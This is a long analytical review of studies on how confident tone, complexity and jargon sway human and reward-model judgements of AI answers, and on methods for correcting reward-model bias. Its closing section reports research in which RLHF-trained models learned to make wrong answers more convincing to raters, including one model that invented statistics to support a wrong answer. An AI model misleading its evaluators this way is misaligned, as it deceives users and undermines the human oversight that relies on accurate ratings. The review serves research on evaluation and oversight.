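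People sometimes judge their own understanding more accurately than this. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that people who used a coding agent understood their code less well than people who used a chatbot, and generally reported understanding it less. Across users, those who reported more understanding tended to score higher on questions about the code and on a task that involved extending it. Working with code may give people more chances to discover what they don't understand than reading an explanation does.

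People can also do better with a model's help and still be overconfident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two studies, with 246 and 452 people, that used LSAT-style reasoning problems. In the smaller study, people with access to a language model scored about 3 points above a baseline but overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

### Perceived understanding without a test

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, measured only people's perceptions. They showed 128 people seven charts of a kind specialists use to show what influenced a model's prediction. Each person saw every chart both with and without an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. The explanations raised average agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01.

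These ratings should rise whether the explanations taught people to read the charts or only sounded sensible. A larger study would measure the increase more precisely but wouldn't show which had happened. Truss and colleagues also found that trust rose mainly among people whose sense of understanding rose, but a good general impression could have raised both. They acknowledge that their results fit either real insight or an illusion of it, and recommend comprehension checks and tests of whether people can detect errors.

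One of their own examples shows why such checks matter. Felt understanding rose most, by 0.53 points, for a heatmap that marked a suspected defect on a circuit board in yellow. According to the explanation, the heatmap shows where the model found something unusual, but not why it occurred or what kind of defect it is. That could help someone read the heatmap while teaching them little about how the model works. Participants may have thought the question was about the heatmap.

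The explanation also included a result from an earlier study, in which such heatmaps raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That result is a good reason to trust the system, even for someone who doesn't understand the chart. A simple test of understanding would be to ask people whether the yellow patch identifies the type of defect, since those who understood the explanation would know that it doesn't.

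Measuring whether people follow a model's advice isn't enough either. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) added a sentence expressing certainty or doubt to a model's reasoning. The 68 participants accepted the model's answer 96% of the time when the reasoning sounded certain and 84% when it sounded doubtful, and they trusted the certain version more. But in the paper's example, the model correctly answers that Miami isn't on the West Coast even when its reasoning first places the city in California. Someone who accepted that answer because the reasoning sounded certain would still have been right, so the acceptance rate doesn't measure whether confident wording made people worse at recognising wrong answers.

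## Confident and complex answers judged by crowdworkers

Researchers can tell whether a confident tone makes people miss more mistakes only if they know how many mistakes the answers contain. Hosking and colleagues estimated that number in 2023, in what seems to be the first direct test of this effect on model answers.

### Errors in cautious and authoritative answers

The researchers asked five models to summarise news articles, describe products or explain how to do something. The models were Falcon, MPT, Llama 2 and two sizes of Command, all much weaker than current models. Each model wrote some answers normally and others under one of four hidden instructions: to sound cautious, sound authoritative, write simply or write like an expert.

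Three separate groups of crowdworkers judged the 1,500 answers. One group gave overall scores, another marked errors, and the third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers instructed the group marking errors to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. For each kind of error, the researchers also checked 300 answers themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

The table shows the percentage of answers with each of three kinds of error, excluding refusals. "Inconsistency" means misrepresenting something in the request, as when a summary changes a figure from the article.

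| Instruction to the model | Factual error: crowdworkers | Factual error: researchers | Inconsistency: crowdworkers | Inconsistency: researchers | Repetition: crowdworkers | Repetition: researchers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| Sound cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 | 1.2 | 10.5 |
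| Write simply | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Write like an expert | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 | 3.2 | 15.2 |

The researchers found factual errors about twice as often in authoritative answers as in cautious ones, but crowdworkers marked them less than a third as often. The cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which may be why they had fewer errors. Crowdworkers still thought the cautious answers had more errors than the ordinary ones.

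The researchers' own percentages are rough because they come from only about 60 answers per instruction. They are consistent with 14 wrong answers out of 57 for the authoritative instruction and 6 out of 48 for the cautious one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The crowdworkers' percentages come from several times as many answers. It's safer to conclude that crowdworkers reported far fewer errors in the authoritative answers, with no sign that those answers were more accurate. The researchers' checks also weren't blind, because the researchers knew what they were testing and could tell an answer's tone by reading it.

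The way the researchers combined the raters' markings may exaggerate the effect of tone. In their first experiment, they took the majority verdict of four raters and counted a tie as half an error, and they describe this experiment's setup as similar. If each rater independently spots 30% of errors, the group records about 22% of them. If an authoritative tone halves each rater's chance to 15%, the group records about 6%. A twofold effect on individual raters would then look almost fourfold in the table.

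Some of the errors that crowdworkers marked may not have been errors, either. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers checked 108 error markings made by crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task, and judged only 45.3% of them correct. Error marking can evidently be unreliable even when nobody has manipulated the text's style.

### Complex answers

Complexity didn't hide factual errors in the same way. Crowdworkers marked errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the expert-style ones, which isn't a significant difference. The researchers found errors in 25.0% of the simple answers and 18.6% of the expert-style ones, so raters in this experiment would have been right to trust the expert-style answers slightly more.

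It's uncertain how valid this comparison is, since those percentages correspond to about 11 wrong answers out of 59 and 15 out of 60. The instructions may have changed the content of the answers as well as the wording. A model told to write for a child may simplify a fact until it's no longer true, while one told to write as an expert may be more careful about the content. Either way, complex wording wouldn't itself make an answer more accurate, and a model could learn to use it without becoming more accurate.

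Repetition is an exception. The researchers found it in 15.2% of the expert-style answers and 1.7% of the simple ones, and crowdworkers missed most of it. Long words may make a repeated point harder to notice, much as jargon can make it harder to notice that an explanation only restates the question.

This result is consistent with the finding that jargon makes empty explanations more satisfying. The crowdworkers were answering a question about facts, and irrelevant neuroscience affects satisfaction more than belief. A recipe or a product description also has content, whereas Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon helped only explanations with almost no content.

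### What the overall scores rewarded

Overall quality scores correlated with ratings of assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Different people gave the quality and style ratings, so the correlations can't come from individual raters who liked an answer and scored it highly on everything. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), an overview of research on people's excessive trust in AI, makes the stronger claim that raters "often prefer confident-sounding responses regardless of correctness".

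The 0.68 is weaker evidence for that claim than it looks, because the third group answered the question "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", and a good answer is usually more persuasive than a bad one. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell whether assertiveness raises perceived quality or good answers seem more assertive.

The hidden instructions also made some answers less useful. When asked how to make sloe gin, the larger Command model normally gave a recipe. Under the cautious instruction, it said it didn't know much about sloe gin, described how to make ordinary gin, and suggested asking a friend. That answer deserves a low score because it doesn't explain how to make sloe gin. Cautious answers received the lowest scores, while authoritative and expert-style answers scored only slightly above ordinary ones. Much of the apparent reward for assertiveness may therefore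 be a penalty for unhelpful caution. Either way, training on such scores with RLHF could make models more assertive.

The researchers' first experiment gives a clearer reason to doubt overall scores. They estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score, using errors that a separate group of crowdworkers had marked. Refusals lowered scores the most, and factual errors and inconsistencies lowered them much less. So when raters give an answer a single score, they may take little off for factual errors, even ones that other ordinary raters can notice.

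### Answers to the wrong request

Asking about errors separately should make it harder for a general impression to affect judgements of fact, but it may not prevent this. In the attention check from that first experiment, raters rated swapped answers (ones written for a different request) as less factual, even though these were no more likely to be false. A description of a pair of boots, for example, is irrelevant to a request about a kettle, but it can still be accurate.

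Raters correctly marked the swapped answers down for irrelevance and inconsistency with the request, and not for repetition, refusal or formatting. However, they also marked more self-contradictions in them.

Some raters may have marked a description of boots as false because the request was about a kettle, even though the instructions said that correct but irrelevant information should pass on both factuality and contradiction. That mistake wouldn't explain the extra contradictions raters reported, since whether an answer contradicts itself doesn't depend on the request. The extra contradictions therefore support Hosking and colleagues' suggestion that a general impression of the answer affected the other ratings.

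The impression an answer gave seems to have influenced how crowdworkers judged errors that take effort to verify, but not obvious ones such as refusals. However, answering the wrong request is a much cruder fault than a cautious tone, so the check can't show how much of the effect of tone arises this way.

### Well-written wrong answers about programming

Programmers can test the code in an answer, so they should depend less on how it reads. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) studied answers from ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They checked ChatGPT's answers against accepted human answers and other sources such as documentation, and found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. They also judged 77% to be wordier than necessary. In a separate sample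 of 2,000 questions, ChatGPT's answers were more formal than people's and scored 13% higher on a measure of confident, influential language.

Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones, each getting through about five questions in 20 minutes. They could run the code and search the web, but couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Even so, they failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. Seven said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, easy-to-read solutions had made them believe it. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although the researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing errors.

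Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. The researchers had chosen eight questions of which ChatGPT got five wrong, so random picks among its answers would have been wrong about 63% of the time. With so few choices, the difference between 77% and 63% means little, but the result does suggest that people weren't choosing ChatGPT mainly when it was right.

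Overall, participants still preferred the human answers 65% of the time and rated them more correct, at 4.41 out of 5 against 3.21 for ChatGPT's. The study can't isolate the effect of style, because nobody saw the same wrong answer in a plainer version. The evidence that style misled participants comes mainly from their own accounts, and people don't always know what influenced them. Participants also correctly guessed which answer was ChatGPT's about 81% of the time, so their opinion of ChatGPT may have affected their ratings.

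*An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023) reports a different result. The researchers preferred ChatGPT's answer to the accepted or most popular human one for 97 of 130 Stack Overflow questions. This doesn't refute the 52% figure, because an answer can contain an error and still be the more useful of two. But the preference alone doesn't show whether those 97 answers were better or only better written.

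Current models make far fewer programming mistakes. In *CodeAssay* (2026), seven models wrote code that passed hidden tests on 77.3% to 98.9% of tasks, although these weren't Stack Overflow questions. The remaining errors may be harder for raters to catch, because someone who checks 50 answers and finds one mistake has little reason to keep checking carefully.

### Later experiments on tone

Later experiments separated tone from content better than the hidden instructions did, though the ones described here didn't vary technical vocabulary. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, came closest to repeating the test of whether a confident tone hides errors. They showed each of 800 crowdworkers a picture and short description of one social situation, along with a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable.

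The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and planted an error in the rest by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They independently changed the tone by swapping a few words, using "might" and "perhaps" in one version and "definitely" and "without doubt" in another. They therefore knew which texts contained errors, and the substance stayed the same when the tone changed. This design also makes it less important that GPT-4V, the model behind the reasoning, is old.

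Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the tone was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. This supports the earlier result with a smaller and more believable effect. The percentages seem to include cases where the reasoning was intact, so part of the drop could come from fewer false alarms. But the drop was largest for reasoning with a missing step, which suggests people did overlook some real errors.

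The confident tone hardly changed how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. This is another reason not to attribute the 0.68 correlation to tone alone. However, agreeing with a moral verdict is different from scoring an answer's quality, and each participant saw only one item. Tone might matter more to someone comparing a hesitant answer with a confident one.

Park and colleagues found a similar result to the swapped-answer check. When the reasoning was intact, 4% of people reported an error in it if the verdict matched the situation's standard label, compared with 27% if the verdict was the opposite. Some may have disliked the verdict. Others may have reasonably inferred that reasoning with a wrong conclusion must contain an error, an inference that raters in the swapped-answer check had no grounds to make.

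In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual participants a difficult geography question and only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants then chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. In every language tested, they relied on strongly worded openings often enough to run a high risk of accepting wrong answers. The wording was a poor guide to accuracy. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to express certainty or doubt in its answers to exam questions, about 15% of its strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 49% for the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models.

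Emphatic wording may add little, since Rathi and colleagues report that people rely even more on replies with no expression of certainty. They rely less on hedged replies. The meaning of a hedge also depends on the language. The same bilingual speakers were more likely to disregard expressions of doubt in Japanese, where such expressions are more common, than in English.

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, likewise found that the most assertive answers weren't always the most convincing. In their preregistered experiment, 304 people judged factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses in a neutral tone changed beliefs most, although the researchers had predicted that more confident responses would have a larger effect. Highly confident responses also moved people towards the AI's position, but were less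 likely to make them switch sides. The AI was always right about the factual claims, so the experiment can't show whether people overlook more errors when the tone is confident.

Hedging can also help people tell right answers from wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 210 people judged puzzle moves from the accompanying messages. Only 36% of the moves were correct. Hedged messages lowered the average rating of how confident the sender seemed from 85.5 to 58.5 out of 100. People accepted slightly fewer of the correct moves (73.7% against 79.0%), but the gap between their acceptance rates for correct and wrong moves grew. With about 42 people in each condition, these differences are uncertain. When the hedging was based on a measure of the model's own uncertainty, people accepted only 60.1% of the correct moves and showed no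 similar improvement in telling them from wrong ones.

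## Jargon in preference datasets and reward models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of jargon than Hosking and colleagues' instruction to write like an expert did. It compared people's choices with reward models' scores on pairs of answers written to differ mainly in jargon, and looked for a preference for jargon in the reward models' training data. It ran the same tests for length, list formatting, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

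### Rewriting an answer twice

The researchers took 100 one-sentence questions that visitors had asked on Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer them. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer for technically proficient readers, using "domain-specific terminology and advanced jargon".

GPT-4o then rewrote the jargon version, replacing the technical terms with simple language for non-experts. These two rewrites form the counterfactual pair. Comparing the jargon version with the original answer wouldn't isolate the effect of jargon, because a model told to change one feature usually changes others too. It might tidy up a clumsy sentence or drop an example. Any such changes that GPT-4o tends to make when rewriting should appear in both rewrites and mostly cancel out.

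The paper illustrates this with a question about the health benefits of regular exercise. The plain version is "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." In the jargon version, healthy blood pressure becomes "hemodynamic homeostasis", and exercise helps with weight because it "promotes adipocyte lipolysis". Adipocyte lipolysis is the breakdown of fat in fat cells, so the jargon version, unlike the plain one, hints at how exercise reduces weight. Few people who ask such a question would understand the jargon.

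Rewriting twice probably made the plain version simpler than GPT-4o's original answer, because the second instruction was to use language that non-experts could easily understand. This is a drawback because each pair compares a deliberately technical answer with a deliberately simple one, and the two differ in readability as well as vocabulary.

The researchers calculated two percentages for each feature. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which a reward model gives the jargon version the higher score:

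Skew = (1/N) Σ 1[s(jargon) > s(plain)]

Here N is the number of pairs, s is the reward model's score, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the majority of human raters disagree:

Miscalibration = (1/N) Σ | 1[s(jargon) > s(plain)] − 1[most raters prefer jargon] |

A model can favour jargon as often as people do but in different cases. Suppose that, out of four pairs, raters prefer the jargon version only in the first and the model prefers it only in the second. Both favour jargon 25% of the time, but they disagree on two of the four pairs, so miscalibration is 50%.

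### How people and reward models judged the pairs

Three people recruited online judged each pair. They could call it a tie, and they had to justify their choice in writing, which may have made them more careful than ordinary raters. The researchers compared the raters' majority verdicts with the scores of four open reward models.

The reward models scored the jargon version higher in 47.5% of pairs on average, while human raters preferred it in only 20.9%, a gap too large to be due to chance. The models still scored the plain version higher slightly more than half the time, so they overvalued jargon relative to the raters but didn't favour it outright.

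This dislike is consistent with Cruz and Lombrozo's finding that replacing plain words with jargon made complete explanations less satisfying. GPT-4o's answers to everyday questions usually have some real content, so they weren't the empty explanations that jargon can make more satisfying. The plain versions may also have been better, but we can't tell because the study didn't measure the accuracy of the answers or what people learned from them. Cardiologists might have judged the exercise answers differently.

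Miscalibration for jargon was above 50%. Random guessing would disagree with the raters half the time, so the reward models' scores did not help predict which version people would choose.

Bharadwaj and colleagues write that an ideal reward model would have a miscalibration rate of zero, but this is unrealistic because the raters often disagreed. For jargon, they report 77.3% agreement on the 91 pairs that remained after they set aside ties and fully split votes. They counted a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so about 29 pairs were unanimous and 62 were two-to-one. Taking the majority made people's dislike of jargon look more uniform than it was. If nobody in those pairs answered "tie", at least 30% of the individual votes went to jargon, compared with 20.9% of the majority verdicts.

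The low agreement also suggests that a second panel of three people would often have reached a different verdict. If every pair had the same 20.9% chance of a majority for jargon, two panels would disagree on 2 × 0.209 × 0.791, or about 33%, of the pairs. The reward models' 50% disagreement rate should therefore be compared with roughly a third, not zero, though it is still well above that.

The researchers also tested the chatbots GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, though newer models have since replaced all three. Their judgments differed most from people's on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

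### Who labelled the training data

All four reward models were trained on a public preference dataset from the company Skywork. To test whether the dataset favoured jargon, the researchers had GPT-4o check 2,500 of its records for technical vocabulary. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. For list formatting, the equivalent figure was 65.5%.

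The 54.4% is a rough estimate. Even if half of the 2,500 pairs differed in jargon, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 51.6% to 57.2%. With fewer than about 500 such pairs, the interval would include 50%.

There is a bigger problem with the interpretation. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these preferences as the choices of human annotators, but most of the labels came from machines. In Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, the collection's creators list the source of each part:

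| Part of the collection | Pairs | Share | Listed source of the labels |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Magpie | 59,539 | 72.6% | ArmoRM, a reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10.4% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 8.8% | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8.2% | People |

Even the last entry seems to be wrong. Skywork used only the training part of WildGuardMix, a dataset about harmful requests. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 checked the labels in that part and people audited a sample of 500. People labelled the separate test set. Skywork then turned the labels into preferences with a simple rule, so nobody had to compare the two answers. Under this rule, a refusal beats a helpful answer if the request is harmful and loses to it if the request is harmless.

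HelpSteer2 is therefore the only part with human judgements of quality. People scored each answer for helpfulness and four other qualities, and Skywork treated the more helpful answer in a pair as the preferred one. The four reward models used a second version of the collection, which omits 4,957 Magpie pairs because they overlapped with a benchmark's test questions, according to 5radar's *Skywork Reward Preference 80K*, a repost of the dataset's description. Omitting them raises the human share only to about 9%.

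If the 2,500 records were a random sample, only about 230 had human labels, so we can infer very little about people's preferences from the overall figure. It would be 54.4% if jargon won 55% of the machine-labelled pairs and 49% of the human-labelled ones, but also if it won 54% and 58% respectively.

The preference for jargon, if it is real, probably came mainly from ArmoRM. For each Magpie request, a model wrote five answers, and the ones ArmoRM scored highest and lowest became the preferred and rejected answers. Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often scored a small model's answers above those of much larger models. They saw this as a possible bias and subtracted a fixed amount from the small model's scores. A preference for jargon could have gone unnoticed in the same scores.

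ArmoRM's preference for the more technical answers might also have been justified. Half of the Magpie pairs are about mathematics and another 14% are about programming, where precise terms are often part of a correct answer.

Machine labels may also help to explain why jargon did well in the training data but badly with human raters, since most of the labels in that data didn't come from people. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest a plausible but less simple explanation, that raters notice jargon more when it is the only difference between two answers.

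*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes Skywork's newer and much larger collection of 40 million preference pairs, for which human-verified labels guided the machine labelling. Human judgements, including any mistakes in them, could influence far more data this way.

### How training could amplify a small preference

A preference of 54.4% seems harmless, but reinforcement learning can turn it into a large change in how a model writes. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, it corresponds to a difference in score of

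ln(0.544 / 0.456) ≈ 0.18

Training with RLHF usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, explain, the best possible result of this trade-off is a model that produces each answer with probability

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(r / β)

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller β lets the model change more.

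Suppose the original model uses jargon in 20% of its answers, so the odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Suppose also that β is 0.1. A bonus of 0.176 (the unrounded figure) multiplies the odds by exp(0.176 / 0.1), or about 5.8. The new odds are about 1.46, which means that the trained model uses jargon in about 59% of its answers. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Answers with jargon after training |
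|---:|---:|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 26% |
| 0.1 | 59% |
| 0.05 | 89% |

This calculation assumes that jargon is the only difference that affects the reward. If technical answers in the training data also tended to be more correct, a reward model might learn to reward correctness and give jargon a smaller bonus or none. The calculation also assumes that the reward model learns the bonus exactly and that training reaches the best possible result. The value of β is hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

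The assumption of a uniform bonus is doubtful, because in the counterfactual pairs the reward models scored jargon higher for some questions and lower for others. Training on such scores would increase jargon where it scored higher and reduce it elsewhere. If a model could choose only between the two rewrites and learned to always produce the higher-scoring one, it would use jargon in 47.5% of its answers. That is less than 59%, but more than twice the rate at which the raters preferred jargon.

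### Adding training pairs in which jargon loses

Style control adjusts public rankings after people have voted, but a reward model's scores feed directly into training, so developers have to correct the reward model itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this by retraining the reward models on counterfactual pairs. They started with Skywork pairs in which neither answer contained jargon, had GPT-4o add jargon to the rejected answer, and kept the original preferred answer as the winner. For jargon, they made 750 pairs and added 250 ordinary examples from Arena so that the new data wouldn't differ too much from real conversations.

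After retraining, the reward models favoured jargon about 22% of the time, down 25.8 percentage points and close to the raters' 20.9%. Miscalibration fell by 17.1 points (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 31). Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

Miscalibration had been above 50%, so it was still at least a third after the repair. A reward model that always chose the plain version would have disagreed with the raters in only 20.9% of pairs. But two panels of raters might also disagree with each other about a third of the time. The repair clearly corrected how often the reward models favoured jargon. We can't tell from these data whether the models also learned when jargon is appropriate, because the raters hardly agreed on that themselves.

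The new pairs mostly train the reward models to penalise jargon in general, since the answer with added jargon always loses. That may suit members of the public asking short questions, but it could lower the scores of good answers written for engineers or doctors. GPT-4o also wrote the new training pairs and the test pairs from the same instruction. The reward models may therefore have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of adding jargon, and the fix might work less well on jargon from other writers.

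The method was less successful for list formatting, where miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy, where it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, although neither change was statistically reliable. The reward models had already favoured lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often, so there was no excess preference to correct. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that average miscalibration across all five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

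The researchers also retrained the reward models on 500 pairs each for jargon, length and vagueness together. This lowered the skew rate for jargon to just over 23% and for length from 60.1% to 45.2%, compared with 33.7% for people. RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%. The researchers didn't use the repaired reward models to train a language model, so they couldn't see how its answers would change.

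### When one correction creates another problem

Lamparth and colleagues argue that this last step is essential. A reward model may overvalue several features that tend to occur together, such as length, confidence and agreement with the user. If developers remove the reward for one of them, training can push the language model further towards another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

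They demonstrated it by training a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a reward model from Skywork's newer series and a penalty for long answers. They repeated the training four times at each of three penalty settings, including one with no penalty. At the strongest setting, every extra 100 tokens (words or parts of words) lowered an answer's reward by 8 points.

As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less predictive of whether it was right. None of this happened without the penalty, so ordinary RLHF wasn't the cause.

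One likely reason is that hedges take up words, so a model under pressure to be brief leaves them out. Misplaced confidence is a less clear explanation for the loss of accuracy, which was large compared with the small rise in confidence. Shorter answers may also have left out reasoning that helped the model reach the right answer. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, which suggests that the penalty hadn't damaged its knowledge in general.

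Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't reliably detect the problem. In their proof, they keep the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same, and change only the language model that developers start from. The test scores stay the same because the test doesn't use the starting model. But training can produce better answers, worse answers, or answers with a new bias, depending on the starting model. This holds even if the test includes perfect information about the quality of each answer.

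RewardBench is a test of this kind, so the stable scores after the jargon repair don't show that the repair would be safe in training. To check this, developers would need to train one language model with the original reward model and another with the corrected one, then compare their answers on quality and every other feature of concern. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and trying more than one starting model.

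A survey of 30 published methods for correcting such biases found none with enough reported evidence to show that it removed one bias without another taking its place. With five of the methods, answer quality fell in at least one setting. Papers on another twelve reported better answers after training or selection, but didn't report all the other features that might have changed.

None of these studies tested how a language model changes when its reward model penalises jargon. Its answers might get longer, because plain language often needs more words ("lipolysis" becomes "the breakdown of fat"). The model could also avoid technical terms by being vague, which would be worse than using them.

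### Editing a reward model without retraining it

A newer method, BiasReducer, corrects a reward model by changing only its last step. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, use the fact that many reward models first turn an answer into a long list of numbers, h, and then calculate the score as a weighted sum:

r = w · h + b

The researchers leave everything except the weights, w, unchanged. They first use ordinary answers and controlled rewrites to find a direction in h, called C, that tracks a feature such as length. They then reduce the part of w that points in that direction:

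new w = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

Setting λ to 1 removes that part completely, and smaller values remove less. For each feature, the researchers choose the λ that changes the scores most without reducing accuracy on a set of known preferences by more than a fixed amount.

For each new dataset, BiasReducer selects the features that most affect the scores, without using information about which answers people preferred. The researchers compared it with two kinds of retraining on five reward models. One of these, like the jargon repair, used counterfactual pairs for particular features. The table shows how often, on average, the reward models scored the preferred answer higher:

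| Test | Original | Retrained on general added pairs | Retrained on counterfactual pairs | BiasReducer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 54.5% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 37.0% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 70.5% | 73.9% |

The largest gain, on Arena-StyleConflict, is weak evidence of improvement because the dataset contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer even though the longer one had at least as much formatting. Any correction that lowers the scores of long answers will raise accuracy on these pairs, even if it lowers them too much. After the edit, the reward models chose the preferred answer about half the time, roughly what random guessing would achieve.

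The researchers also trained two small language models with one of the edited reward models, which is part of what Lamparth and colleagues ask for. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results. For Qwen3-4B, the edited reward model led to better answers than the original (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10) and shorter ones (285 words against 331). For Llama-3.2-3B, quality was almost identical (4.01 against 4.02), but the answers were less wordy. Both language models also became less sycophantic. The main results don't include confidence or factual accuracy, which both went wrong in the length-penalty experiment.

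BiasReducer works with seven features, none of which is jargon: length, wordiness, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. Adding jargon would require a way to measure technical vocabulary and a set of controlled rewrites, which could be generated with the instructions Bharadwaj and colleagues gave GPT-4o. Setting the size of the correction would be harder, because the known preferences that limit it come from the Skywork collection, where most of the labels come from ArmoRM.

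## The dispute over whether training on ratings makes wrong answers more convincing

Training can amplify a small preference in the ratings, as the arithmetic for jargon showed, but that doesn't necessarily make a model's mistakes harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does by having people judge models' answers from before and after training. People accepted many more of the wrong answers from after training. Other researchers then examined the code and found that, for one of the two tasks, the model was trained without most of the text it needed.

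### Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program

In one task, the model read passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words). For each question about a passage, it chose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other task, the model wrote programs to solve coding problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

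The researchers trained two small models, Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. For reading, they tried a general reward model trained on Arena votes and a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests. This imitated people in a pilot study, who typically wrote two or three simple tests and checked whether the program passed. The rule's results correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

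Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether the model had produced an answer before or after training.

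| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were correct about as often as before. Raters hadn't simply become more generous to everything, which we can check from the table. If correctness stays the same, accepting an extra wrong answer adds an error, and accepting an extra right answer removes one. Therefore:

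extra wrong answers accepted = (rise in approval + rise in errors) / 2

extra right answers accepted = (rise in approval − rise in errors) / 2

For programming, the share of all programs that were wrong but approved rose by about 14.4 percentage points, while the share that were correct and approved fell by about 0.1 points, so practically all the extra approval went to wrong programs. For reading with the general reward model, the shares of wrong and correct answers that were approved rose by 8.4 and 1.0 points.

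Raters didn't try less hard on the trained model's answers, either. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after training, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). After training, error rates rose for 76% of raters on the reading task when the model was trained with the general reward model, and for 90% of the programmers.

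The sizes of the increases are less certain, because the false positive rates seem to come from about 100 wrong answers per model. That would make each increase uncertain by about 13 points in either direction. Most people read only about 700 words in three minutes, so the raters on the reading task couldn't have read the whole passage. They did little better than guessing even before the model was trained on ratings.

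In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for correct answers. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused most of the increase, and that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

### Invented evidence and tidier arguments

The raters had to explain their judgements. In one reading example, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with economic statistics that Wen and colleagues say it had made up. The rater agreed with the answer, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". In another, the model defended a wrong answer with selected fragments of a story about aliens, and the rater thought the model had provided the necessary evidence.

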